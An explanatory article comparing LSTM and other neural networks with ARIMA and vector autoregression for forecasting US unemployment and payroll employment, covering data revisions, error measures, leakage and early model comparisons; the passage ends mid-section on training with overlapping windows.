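# Neural networks and classical econometric models for forecasting unemployment and employment

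## Labour-market series and how forecasts of them are scored

Unemployment and employment forecasts predict official statistics, usually a few months to a couple of years ahead. Central banks use them when setting interest rates, and governments use them when planning budgets and benefit payments. For about half a century economists have made many of these forecasts with linear models. The two standard ones are ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own past values, past changes and past forecast errors, and vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several series from the recent past of all of them. More recently researchers have tried neural networks, whose thousands or millions of adjustable weights can represent nonlinear relationships. A common choice is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a learned memory from one period to the next. Published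 comparisons differ on which kind of model forecasts better, and some of the difference comes more from the data and the scoring methods than from the models.

### The three series

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Census Bureau conducts the interviews and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, counts people as employed if they did any paid work in the survey week. It counts them as unemployed if they had no job, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the past four weeks, or if they were waiting for recall from a temporary layoff. These two groups make up the labour force, and the unemployment rate is the share of it that is unemployed. People who stop looking for work leave the labour force, so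 the rate can fall without any hiring. In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the rate fell by 0.1 percentage points to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

Payroll employment is a count of jobs. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects reports for its Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. These cover some 622,000 worksites and 26% of all employees outside farming, according to the Bureau's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*. Newspapers usually quote the monthly change in the number of jobs.

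Job openings are vacancies that employers are trying to fill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates them every month from about 20,700 workplaces, according to its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* filing. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October 2026 (ABC News, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October*, 2026). The openings rate reached 7.5% in March 2022, fell to 4.0% by December 2025 and stood at 4.6% in October 2026 (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026).

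These series differ greatly in length. DatasetIQ, a site that republishes official data, lists payroll employment from January 1939 and the unemployment rate from January 1948, which gives 1,055 monthly payroll figures and 946 unemployment rates up to November 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has job openings only from December 2000, or 311 figures up to October 2026. It advises caution with the earliest of these because the survey had not yet reached its full sample. Even a small LSTM with 50 memory units has more than 10,000 weights to learn, far more than the number of observations in any of these series.

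Few countries have labour-force data as long-running and frequent as those of the US. In a history of the US household survey, Bregger (1984) called it probably the oldest continuous monthly household survey in the world. Many countries survey their labour force quarterly. Britain began continuous quarterly interviewing only in 1992, so its series has fewer than 140 quarters, and statisticians have to reconstruct earlier figures from other sources.

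### How the series behave

In an ordinary month, the unemployment rate moves by a tenth of a point or not at all. The simplest forecast, that the next value will equal the last observed one, is therefore hard to beat at short range. Forecasters call it the persistence forecast.

The unemployment rate also rises faster than it falls. The US rate climbed from 4.4% in May 2007 to 10.0% in October 2009 and did not return to 4.4% until the spring of 2017. It rose even faster in the 2020 pandemic. An ordinary linear model uses the same coefficients in good times and bad, so it has no natural way to represent this asymmetry. A neural network could have an advantage here, but it has few recessions to learn from. The United States had twelve between 1948 and 2020, and the job openings series covers three of them.

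Employment varies with the seasons, as shops take on staff before Christmas and schools cut staff in summer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates this pattern and removes it, and most forecasting studies use the seasonally adjusted series. For payrolls, the Bureau re-estimates the pattern every month with the newest data, and once a year it revises the latest five years of adjusted figures. An adjusted figure for 2023 therefore depends partly on data from 2024 and 2025.

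Survey error adds noise that no model can forecast. In September 2025 the unemployment rate had to move by 0.21 points in a month before the Bureau would treat the change as statistically significant. The standard error for the monthly change in payrolls is about 74,000 jobs, which gives a 90% margin of error of roughly plus or minus 122,000. Analysts expected a gain of around 90,000 jobs in November 2026 and missed by 96,000. Even a forecaster who knew the true figure would miss by at least that much in about one month out of five because of sampling error alone.

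### Revisions and a missing month

The first payroll estimate is based on incomplete survey responses, and the Bureau revises it in each of the next two months. In early December 2026, these revisions lowered the combined job estimates for September and October by 78,000, as PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The early figures also include a modelled allowance for firms that have just opened or closed. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* that this allowance can make initial estimates less accurate when the economy is changing quickly.

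A larger correction, the benchmark revision, comes once a year, when the Bureau replaces its March estimate with a near-complete count drawn mainly from employers' unemployment insurance records. The Bureau cut its March 2024 estimate by 598,000 jobs. For March 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reports a cut of 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with a ten-year average absolute revision of 0.2%. Of that cut, 861,000 was benchmark error, the most since 902,000 in 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gives a much smaller preliminary cut of 79,000 for March 2026. The final figure is due in February 2027.

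The Bureau spreads each correction evenly over the preceding year, so the 2025 revision lowered the average monthly change by about 72,000 jobs. New seasonal factors can change individual months by more. Bernal and Khan's *CES National Benchmark Article* reports that revisions cut the January 2024 gain from 256,000 to 119,000 and raised the December 2024 gain from 256,000 to 307,000. The unemployment rate has no comparable benchmark, and its later revisions are small.

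A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps old vintages in an archive called ALFRED. It also hosts FRED-MD, a public monthly database of about 126 US macroeconomic series that many forecasting studies use for their tests. FRED-MD includes the unemployment rate and payrolls, but it measures vacancies with an index of help-wanted advertising, which goes back further than the job openings survey.

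The household survey permanently lacks an unemployment rate for October 2025, because interviewing stopped while the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*). The Bureau did not collect the data afterwards. It prints a dash in its tables, computed the 2025 average from eleven months and issued no fourth-quarter figure. According to The Washington Times (2025), this was the first time the Labor Department had failed to publish a rate. The payroll series has an October figure, which the Bureau published together with November's.

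Anyone who forecasts the rate must now decide how to handle the missing October value. Linear interpolation between September and November makes the October value depend on November's, so a model tested on forecasting November from that October value already has information about November.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster can predict either the level of a series or its change. For a forecast one month ahead, the error is the same size either way, because the forecaster already knows the last level and just adds the predicted change to it. But how bad the error looks depends heavily on the choice, as a small invented example shows.

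Suppose a country's unemployment rate over six months of training data was 3.9, 4.0, 3.9, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2 percent. Two methods then forecast the next five months, one month at a time, each using the true rates up to the month before. The first is the persistence forecast, which repeats the last rate, and the second is a deliberately crude rule that always adds 0.1 percentage points to it.

| Month | Actual rate | Persistence forecast | Add-a-tenth rule |
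|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The error in each month is the actual value minus the forecast. The usual measures condense the errors as follows:

- RMSE (root mean squared error): square the errors, average them, take the square root. The result is in the units of the series, and one large miss can dominate it.
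- MAPE (mean absolute percentage error): divide each error by the actual value, ignore the sign, and average.
- sMAPE (symmetric MAPE): the same, but divide by the average of the actual and the forecast, both taken without their signs. No month can score above 200%.
- MASE (mean absolute scaled error): divide the average absolute error by the average absolute error of a naive forecast within the training data. Here the naive forecast is persistence, and its training error is 0.1 points.
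- RMSFE ratio: divide a model's root mean squared forecast error (the RMSE under another name) by that of a benchmark over the same months. Below 1, the model is more accurate.

| Measure | Persistence forecast | Add-a-tenth rule |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.118 points | 0.110 points |
| MAPE | 2.23% | 1.81% |
| sMAPE | 2.26% | 1.79% |
| MASE | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| RMSFE ratio to persistence | 1 | 0.93 |

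Every comparison of forecasting models needs a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Without one, a reader who sees a MAPE of 1.81% can't tell that persistence gets 2.23%. A chart can mislead in the same way, because even persistence forecasts one month ahead follow the true line closely, one month late. A network may also beat ARIMA only because the ARIMA model is less accurate than persistence.

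Scoring the same forecasts on the monthly change leaves the RMSE the same but makes the MAPE undefined, because the rate did not change in month 1 and the formula divides by zero. Dropping that month gives the rule a MAPE of 62.5%, compared with 1.81% on the level. If the rate had risen by a hundredth of a point in month 1, the percentage error for that month alone would have been 900%. A real example is the analysts' payroll forecast for November 2026, which missed by 96,000 jobs. That is an error of about 0.06% when measured against total employment of around 158 million, but 1,600% when measured against the actual change of minus 6,000.

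The sMAPE cannot exceed 200%, but it reaches that maximum whenever the forecast and the outcome have opposite signs, however small both are. A forecast of "no change" also scores 200% in every month with any change at all.

The MASE is safer because it avoids dividing by small monthly changes, but its scaling factor comes from the training period. If that period contains a large jump and the test period is calm, every method, including persistence, scores well below 1. Judging whether a model adds anything therefore requires scoring a benchmark on the same test months.

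Even then, the gap may be due to chance. The standard check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each month, it subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's. It then averages these differences and divides the average by its standard error. A result beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. In the example, the differences are −0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.03. Their average is 0.002 and the standard error is about 0.010, so the statistic is 0.2 and the rule's 7% advantage is indistinguishable from chance. If the differences kept varying this much, an advantage of that size would need about 500 months of data, or more than forty years, to become significant.

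### Horizons, origins and leakage

The horizon is how many periods ahead a forecast looks. The scores above are one-step scores, since each forecast started from the true value of the month before. A budget office forecasting next year's unemployment rate doesn't yet have those monthly values, so it must either train a separate model for each horizon or iterate, feeding each month's forecast back in as if it were data. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so one-step scores are a poor guide to accuracy a year ahead, and comparing one model's one-step errors with another's twelve-step errors doesn't show which model is more accurate.

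When all five months are forecast at once from the end of the training data, the persistence forecast is 4.2 throughout and the add-a-tenth rule gives 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. The RMSFE ratio drops from 0.93 to 0.41. The rule looks much better because the rate happened to rise. If the rate had fallen along the mirror-image path, the ratio would have been 2.23.

Many studies train on a single stretch of data, say the first 80% of a series, and forecast the rest, so their results depend on whether the final stretch held a recession or a long calm. Rolling-origin evaluation reduces this risk by testing forecasts from many dates. The researcher fits the model only on data up to a chosen date, forecasts, moves the date forward by a month and repeats, perhaps several hundred times, then averages the errors separately for each horizon. At longer horizons, neighbouring forecasts overlap and their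 errors are correlated, so the Diebold–Mariano test needs a standard error that allows for this. The method also takes a lot of computation for a large network, which the researcher may have to retrain at every step.

These scoring methods assume that the model uses no information from after the forecast date. Using such information is called leakage, and it can be hard to spot. For example, a researcher may scale the data by the highest and lowest values of the whole series, including the test period, randomly split overlapping stretches of the series between training and test sets, or choose the network's size by its score on the test months.

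Two further kinds of data leakage matter for economic forecasting. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) describes both for time-series foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many series and applied to new ones. The first is temporal contamination, in which a network pretrained on data up to 2024 may already have been trained on the 2015 unemployment figures that a researcher then uses to test it. The second is revision bias, which arises when a model learns from corrected figures that nobody had at the time. For example, a test that uses a payroll gain of 119,000 for January 2024 relies on a number that did not exist until February 2025. The remedy is to train and test on data vintages, which ALFRED makes possible for US data.

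## The case for ARIMA and vector autoregression

Economists who prefer linear models for labour-market forecasts argue mainly that the series are short and noisy and cover few recessions. They therefore expect a model that can fit almost any pattern to fit mostly noise, and an equation with a handful of coefficients to forecast at least as well. *Inside the black box* (Chung, 2023) similarly attributes economists' limited use of neural networks to small macroeconomic samples and infrequent data, although its own results favour recurrent networks for predicting recessions.

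The argument for linear models holds even in a nonlinear economy, provided the nonlinear part is too weak or too rare to estimate well. In 2002, Stefan Lundbergh and Timo Teräsvirta tested this by generating a million values from an equation that stays near one average for a long time and occasionally moves to another. They picked out 6,282 moments when the series was moving between averages. For each moment they fitted two models to 1,000 values: a nonlinear model of exactly the form that had produced the data, and a simple linear model of the changes. The nonlinear model forecast better up to thirteen periods ahead but then lost its advantage, because they had to estimate its coefficients. The US payroll series also has roughly 1,000 values, and payroll forecasters don't know the true form of the equation.

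### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the standard way of building such a model in 1970.

The forecaster usually starts by differencing the series, which means replacing it with its month-to-month changes. The unemployment rate can stay high or low for years, so its long-run average is a poor guide to next month's value, but the changes stay close to zero. If the changes are also unpredictable, the series is a random walk and no forecast beats persistence. The "integrated" in ARIMA refers to differencing, because the forecaster has to add the predicted changes back up to get the level.

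The autoregressive part predicts the next change from past ones. With one past change, the equation is

d(t) = c + φ d(t−1) + e(t)

where d(t) is the change in month t, c is a constant, φ is a coefficient estimated from the data and e(t) is the surprise, the part of the change that the equation misses. Suppose unemployment has just risen from 4.0% to 4.1%, c is zero and φ is 0.4. The forecast change for next month is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 points, which gives a rate of 4.14%. The month after, it is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 points, which gives about 4.16%. Each further change is 0.4 times the one before, so together they add up to 0.04 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.067 points, and the forecast levels off at about 4.17%.

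This forecast differs very little from persistence. If 0.4 were the true coefficient, knowing it would cut the RMSE one month ahead by about 8% relative to persistence, and no network could do better on data that followed this rule. The advantage shrinks further ahead because new surprises account for nearly all of the error. If the typical monthly surprise is 0.15 points, the model's typical error a year ahead is about 0.82 points, less than 1% below that of persistence.

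The moving-average part corrects for the latest surprise:

d(t) = c + φ d(t−1) + e(t) + θ e(t−1)

A moving-average term suits survey data because an unlucky sample may push the measured rate up by 0.1 points in one month, and a fresh sample will probably bring some of that back down. If its coefficient θ is −0.3, a surprise of 0.1 points lowers the next forecast change by 0.03 points. Forecasters write ARIMA(p,d,q) for a model with p past changes, d rounds of differencing and q past surprises, so the unemployment example above is an ARIMA(1,1,0).

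Adding terms always improves the fit to past data, so the forecaster needs a rule for when to stop. An information criterion penalises each extra coefficient. The Schwarz criterion, also known as BIC, is

log s² + p log(n) / n

where s² is the average squared error within the sample, p is here the total number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. The forecaster fits models of several sizes and keeps the one with the lowest value. With 76 quarters of data, an extra coefficient has to cut the squared error by about 5.5% to earn its place. With 946 months, the length of the US unemployment series, 0.7% is enough. The Akaike criterion replaces log(n) with 2 and so admits larger models. Programs such as AutoARIMA now run the whole search automatically.

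Employment figures without seasonal adjustment need seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA). The forecaster also subtracts the change in the same month a year earlier from each month's change, and can add autoregressive and moving-average terms at a lag of twelve months. If employers added 400,000 jobs last November, a model with only the two differences forecasts the same gain this November. A moving-average term at twelve months reduces that forecast if last November's hiring was unexpectedly strong.

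### Vector autoregression

An ARIMA model of unemployment uses only past unemployment. Other series may change earlier, since a firm can withdraw a vacancy more quickly than it can dismiss someone. A VAR includes these series and forecasts each one from its own recent past and that of the others. In a hypothetical VAR, the forecast change in unemployment is 0.3 times its last change minus 0.2 times the last change in the job openings rate. If unemployment has just risen by 0.1 percentage points and the openings rate has fallen by 0.3, the forecast is a rise of 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 points. A second equation forecasts the openings rate from the same two inputs. The forecaster can feed both forecasts back into the equations to look further ahead.

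Christopher Sims brought the method into macroeconomics in 1980. In general form it is

y(t) = c + A₁y(t−1) + … + Aₚy(t−p) + e(t)

where y(t) is a list of k series, c is a list of constants and each A is a k-by-k table of coefficients. Each equation has p lags of k series plus a constant, or kp + 1 coefficients, so the whole model has k(kp + 1). Eight series with six lags need 8 × 49 = 392 coefficients. The 126 series of the FRED-MD database with just two lags need 126 × 253 = 31,878. That is about three times as many as a small LSTM with 50 memory units has weights, so a linear model can be just as overgrown as a network.

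In regression theory, estimating m coefficients from n observations multiplies the expected squared forecast error by about n / (n − m), compared with knowing the coefficients. FRED-MD has about 800 months of data, starting in 1959. Estimation therefore raises the expected squared error by about 7% for an equation with 49 coefficients and about 46% for one with 253. In the ARIMA example, knowing φ reduced the squared error by only 16%. With twelve lags of all 126 series, each equation would have 1,513 coefficients, more than there are months, so ordinary least squares would have no unique solution.

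### Shrinkage and factors

Bayesian VARs deal with this by starting each coefficient at a default value and moving it only as far as the data warrant. The usual default is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman and colleagues developed around 1980 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the University of Minnesota. It assumes that every series is a random walk, so the coefficient on a series' own last value starts at 1 and all the others start at 0. The prior lets coefficients on distant lags move less than those on recent lags, and coefficients on other series move less than those on a series' own past.

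For a single coefficient, the result is roughly a weighted average of the default and the least-squares estimate. The weight on the estimate is

prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error)

Suppose the least squares estimate of another series' effect on unemployment is 0.30, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10. If the standard error is 0.20, the estimate gets a weight of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2 and the coefficient shrinks to 0.06. If the standard error is 0.05, the weight is 0.8 and the coefficient shrinks only to 0.24. One overall setting controls the strength of the prior. With the tightest prior the model gives persistence forecasts, and with the loosest it is an ordinary VAR.

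Marta Bańbura, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin showed in 2010 that Bayesian vector autoregression (VAR) works with more than a hundred series if the forecaster tightens the prior as the model grows. With that adjustment, the larger models forecast better than small VARs.

Many economic series rise and fall together, so a few averages can represent most of them. Factor models compute these averages before forecasting. The forecaster puts all the series on a common scale and finds the weighted averages, called principal components or factors, that account for as much of their joint movement as possible. James Stock and Mark Watson popularised this approach in 2002. An equation that forecasts the change in unemployment from four factors and its own last change has six coefficients, including the constant. A two-lag VAR of unemployment and the four factors has 5 × 11 = 55, compared with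 31,878 for a two-lag VAR of the full set of series. The factor weights are also estimated from the data, but every series contributes to those estimates.

ARIMA models and vector autoregressions (VARs) remain the standard benchmarks for new models, and they have also been used to generate training data for them. Carriero and colleagues estimated Bayesian VARs, factor models and ARIMA models on old data vintages, simulated series from them, and used those series to adapt their network MACROCAST to economic data.

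### The first comparisons with neural networks

Economists began to test neural networks against these linear models in the 1990s. The networks were small and of the feedforward type, which takes a fixed list of recent values as input and keeps no memory. The usual form was

forecast = linear equation + λ₁G(z₁) + … + λ_qG(z_q)

where each z is a weighted sum of the inputs, G(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve, and each curve is a "hidden unit". With no hidden units the network is simply a linear regression, so the comparison shows directly whether the curves help.

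Swanson and White ran this test in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting* (1995, published in a journal in 1997), using nine quarterly US series, including the unemployment rate. To avoid revised data, they collected the first published figures from every monthly issue of the government's Survey of Current Business from 1960 to 1993. They estimated each model on a moving window of up to 76 quarters and forecast 45 quarters, from the third quarter of 1982 to the third quarter of 1993, one and four quarters ahead. But they scored the forecasts against the final revised data.

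The network started each quarter as a linear equation. The procedure added inputs one at a time as long as the Schwarz criterion improved, then added up to five hidden units in the same way. A second model used the same procedure without the hidden units. A third kept a fixed linear specification and re-estimated only its coefficients. For unemployment, this equation had only four terms: a constant, the last unemployment rate and the last values of two other indicators.

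The errors below, in percentage points, are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Swanson and White reported for unemployment.

| Model | RMSE, one quarter ahead | RMSE, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| Fixed linear equation | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Linear, specification chosen anew each quarter | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Neural network, specification chosen anew each quarter | 0.31 | 0.89 |

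One quarter ahead, the procedure never added a hidden unit for unemployment, so the network and the second linear model were identical. Four quarters ahead, it used hidden units in 22% of the forecasts, and the average error rose. Yet within the estimation windows, the network had a slightly better Schwarz score than the linear model (−0.844 against −0.834). This matches the prediction by advocates of linear models that extra flexibility improves the fit to past data but worsens the forecast.

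The evidence is thin, though, because the forty-five year-ahead forecasts overlap heavily, and Swanson and White tested each model for significance against a survey of professional forecasters, not the other models. The 0.04-point gap between the network and the linear model could easily be due to chance. All three models beat persistence by a much larger margin, around 20% or more four quarters ahead, and a four-coefficient equation was enough to achieve this.

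The network had the lowest squared error for only one of the nine series, net exports. Swanson and White concluded that reselecting the specification each quarter was promising but explicit nonlinearity added little. A companion paper, *Forecasting economic time series using flexible versus fixed specification* (1997), was more favourable to flexible models, but these included linear models as well as networks.

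The largest early comparison was Stock and Watson's *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, circulated in 1998. They forecast 215 monthly US series one, six and twelve months ahead with 49 methods, each using only a series' own past. For most series, the data began in 1959 and the test forecasts ran from 1973 to 1996. Each month they re-estimated every model on the data up to that month, with a separate version for each horizon. The methods included autoregressions, exponential smoothing, neural networks with one or two hidden layers, and smooth transition autoregressions, which move gradually between two linear equations as the series changes.

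Averaged over all the series, an autoregression was the best single method for forecasts six and twelve months ahead. The best version used a statistical test to decide whether to difference the series. One month ahead, the best network was slightly better than the best autoregression, with an average squared error of 0.99 times that of a simple benchmark, compared with 1.00 for the autoregression.

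Even that small lead depended on a safety rule. Networks sometimes produced absurd forecasts, so Stock and Watson replaced any forecast change larger than all those previously seen in the series with a forecast of no change. Without the rule, autoregressions were the best single methods at every horizon, and no individual nonlinear method ranked higher than fifteenth on squared error. The rule is reasonable, since a human forecaster would presumably also discard an absurd number, but a network in practical use needs one.

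The result was closer for labour-market series. Stock and Watson compared one automatically specified model from each of three families on 29 employment and unemployment series, with the safety rule in place. The counts below, calculated from their percentages, show how many of the 29 series each model forecast best.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 15 | 14 | 8 |
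| Neural network | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Smooth transition autoregression | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The autoregression was the most accurate model for about half the series at one month but for fewer than a third at twelve, about the share expected by chance if the three models were equally good. Stock and Watson also averaged the forecasts of all 21 linear methods and, separately, of all 27 nonlinear ones, giving more weight to methods with a better record. The nonlinear average was more accurate than the linear one for 24 of the 29 series at one month, 23 at six and 24 at twelve.

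This is the best evidence in the early literature that labour-market series contain some usable nonlinearity. But the counts don't show how large the advantage was, and many of the 29 series move together, so they are not 29 independent tests. Stock and Watson noted that seasonal adjustment may introduce some nonlinearity. An average of 27 nonlinear methods is also very different from the single network that most later studies train.

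Averaging forecasts worked best in the study. A simple average of the forecasts from all 49 methods had a squared error 13% below the benchmark's at twelve months. Choosing whichever method had the best record so far did 10% worse than the benchmark, evidently because past records were too noisy to predict which method would do best next.

The networks were also hard to fit. Stock and Watson got different networks and forecasts when they started the fitting procedure from different random values. Searching longer for a better fit to past data didn't improve the forecasts on average. They were therefore reluctant to recommend networks even for forecasts one month ahead, where networks had done best. In a 2011 working paper, Kock and Teräsvirta also wrote that networks are hard to estimate because they are strongly nonlinear, and that the data cannot determine a unique set of weights. For example,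 swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the forecasts.

Later work was more favorable to nonlinear models, though less so to neural networks. Terasvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005), in *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks*, compared these models on 47 monthly series from the G7 economies. They suspected that earlier studies had put nonlinear models at a disadvantage by fixing their specifications in advance, so they let each model's specification change as new data arrived. Smooth transition autoregressions then generally forecast better than linear ones.

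The results for networks were mixed. At long horizons, a network whose weights were restrained by Bayesian regularisation, a relative of the shrinkage in a Bayesian VAR, was more accurate than one built up unit by unit. This comparison does not show that either network had a clear advantage over the linear model. The main findings also pool all 47 series, so they do not settle which model forecasts unemployment best.

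Networks had a somewhat better record on European data. In *Why do nonlinear models provide poor macroeconomic forecasts?*, Elliott and Calhoun cite Massimiliano Marcellino's 2004 study of euro-area series, where networks and smooth transition models did best at short horizons. They add that when the nonlinear models lost to linear ones, their forecasts were often very poor. A central bank that has to publish a forecast every quarter may reasonably prefer a model that rarely does very badly, even if it is also rarely the best.

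### What the linear view concedes

An ARIMA model can't respond to a jump in layoffs or a collapse in vacancies until the unemployment rate itself moves. VARs and factor models can, because they use other series as well, but they have more coefficients to estimate.

Both kinds of model still treat upturns and downturns alike. With φ at 0.4, a rise of 0.1 points leads to a forecast of a further 0.04-point rise, and an equal fall to a forecast of a further 0.04-point fall. Unemployment rises faster than it falls, so a single coefficient is a compromise between the two phases. Most of the data come from long expansions, so the coefficient probably fits them better than recessions, when forecasts matter most. Econometric remedies include threshold and Markov-switching models, which use different coefficients in different phases of the business cycle.

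The early comparisons also covered only a narrow range of networks. Stock and Watson tested networks that took at most three past values as input and kept no information from one month to the next. They noted that networks with more lags, or recurrent networks, might do better.

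## The case for LSTM networks trained on one country's data

Some researchers argue that recurrent networks can forecast better than linear models even when trained only on one country's statistics. Cook and Smalter Hall made this argument at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City in *Macroeconomic Indicator Forecasting with Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A vector autoregression (VAR) can represent nonlinear behaviour only if the researcher already knows its form and adds the right terms. The researcher must also choose the lags, the series and the treatment of trends, even though VARs are meant to avoid strong assumptions about the economy. A large enough network can approximate almost any relationship, so training can find the form without the researcher specifying it.

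Advocates expect these networks to help more at longer forecast horizons. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network Models for Forecasting and Quantifying Uncertainty* (2017) cites two works, including the 2005 G7 study *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks*, for the view that linear models forecast unemployment well at short range and nonlinear ones generally do better further ahead. In the 2017 paper's application to six Midwestern states, a recurrent network seemed to be the most accurate model of the fall in unemployment after the 2008 recession.

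### Inside an LSTM cell

A simple recurrent network works through a series one month at a time. Each month it computes a new output from the latest figure and its own previous output:

h(t) = tanh(Wx(t) + Uh(t−1) + b)

Here x(t) is the month's input, h(t) is the output, W and U are weights, b is a constant and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Old information fades fast in this design. If U is 0.5, the influence of an old figure at least halves every month, so less than 1/4,000 of it remains after a year. The signal that training uses to adjust the weights fades in the same way, so it is very hard for the network to learn that something a year ago mattered.

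Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to solve this problem. It has a second quantity, the cell state c(t), which can pass from month to month almost unchanged. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control what stays in the cell state, what enters it and what leaves it. Each gate uses the S-shaped curve G from the early networks. The forget gate, which Felix Gers and colleagues added a few years later, sets the share of the old cell state to keep:

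f(t) = G(W₁x(t) + U₁h(t−1) + b₁)

The input gate i(t) sets how much new information to admit, and a separate formula computes the new information g(t):

i(t) = G(W₂x(t) + U₂h(t−1) + b₂)

g(t) = tanh(W₃x(t) + U₃h(t−1) + b₃)

The new cell state is what remains of the old one plus what the input gate admits:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

Finally, the output gate o(t) sets how much of the cell state to pass on:

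o(t) = G(W₄x(t) + U₄h(t−1) + b₄)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

After the last month of input, a linear equation converts h(t) into a forecast. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, the cell state still holds about 70% of a piece of information three years later.

A cell with a single unit and invented weights shows how this differs from ARIMA. Let x be the month's change in the unemployment rate, in tenths of a point. The forget gate is G(2x + 2.2), the input gate is G(2x − 1), the new information is tanh(x), the output gate is fixed at 0.9 and the weights on h(t−1) are zero. The forecast for next month's change is 0.1 × h(t) points. In the example, the unemployment rate rises by 0.2 points, stays level for five months and then falls by 0.2 points. The last column gives the forecasts of an ARIMA(1,1,0) with φ = 0.4, as in the earlier example.

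| Month | Change in rate | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell state | LSTM forecast of next change | ARIMA forecast of next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | +0.065 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.83 | +0.061 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.54 | +0.045 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.07 | +0.006 | −0.08 |

The rise opens the input gate and leaves a large cell state, which then shrinks by a tenth in each quiet month. The fall nearly closes the input gate and clears most of the memory. The ARIMA model forecasts no change after a single quiet month, and its response to a fall is the same as its response to a rise, with the sign reversed. Adding lags would make the effects of past changes last longer, but a linear model can't make the effects of rises last longer than those of falls. These weights are hand-picked, and a real network has to learn something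 like them from data that contain only a few recessions.

### The GRU and the encoder-decoder

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a simpler version. It has no separate cell state, and one update gate z(t) does the work of both the forget and input gates:

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) × h(t−1) + z(t) × g(t)

With z at 0.1, the unit keeps 90% of its old output and takes 10% from the new information. These two shares must add up to one, whereas an LSTM can keep nearly all of its old state and still add a large new item, as in month 1 of the example. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old output is used to compute g(t).

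The encoder-decoder was first designed for language tasks such as translation. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads the input sequence, and its final state becomes the starting state of a second network, the decoder, which produces the output. Cook and Smalter Hall expected this to help at long horizons. A plain LSTM that forecasts twelve months ahead has to go directly from the last observed month to the target. In an encoder-decoder, the encoder can in effect forecast one step ahead, and the decoder can extend that forecast step by step.

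### Counting the weights

An LSTM with m inputs and n units has four sets of weights, one for each gate and one for the new information. Each set has m × n weights on the inputs, n × n weights on the previous outputs and n constants. The total is

4(n(m + n) + n)

An LSTM with one input and 32 units has 4 × (32 × 33 + 32) = 4,352 weights. A GRU of the same size has three sets of weights instead of four, for a total of 3,264. An ARIMA(1,1,1) has three coefficients. Even this small LSTM has more than four weights for each month of the US unemployment series.

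Part of the LSTM's appeal is that its number of weights grows slowly as the forecaster adds data. Each extra indicator adds only 128 weights to a 32-unit LSTM, and a longer input history adds none, because the same weights apply in every month. With all 126 series of FRED-MD, the LSTM has 20,352 weights whether it reads twelve months or twenty-four. One equation of a VAR with the same series grows from 1,513 coefficients with twelve lags to 3,025 with twenty-four. Later designs for forecasting several series together build on recurrent networks, including Deep VAR, which replaces the linear equations of a VAR with LSTMs, and LSTNet, which combines recurrent units with filters that detect short patterns.

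### Training on a short series

Training needs many examples, but a forecaster has only one history of US unemployment. The usual solution is to cut it into overlapping windows and pair each window with the rate that follows it. With a three-month window, the six training rates from the invented example (3.9, 4.0, 3.9, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2) give three examples: the first window with 3.9 as the answer, the second with 4.1 and the third with 4.2. A 36-month window turns the real US series into about 900 examples. Neighbouring examples share 35 of their 36 inputs, though, so the 900 examples contain much less independent information than 900 separate histories would.

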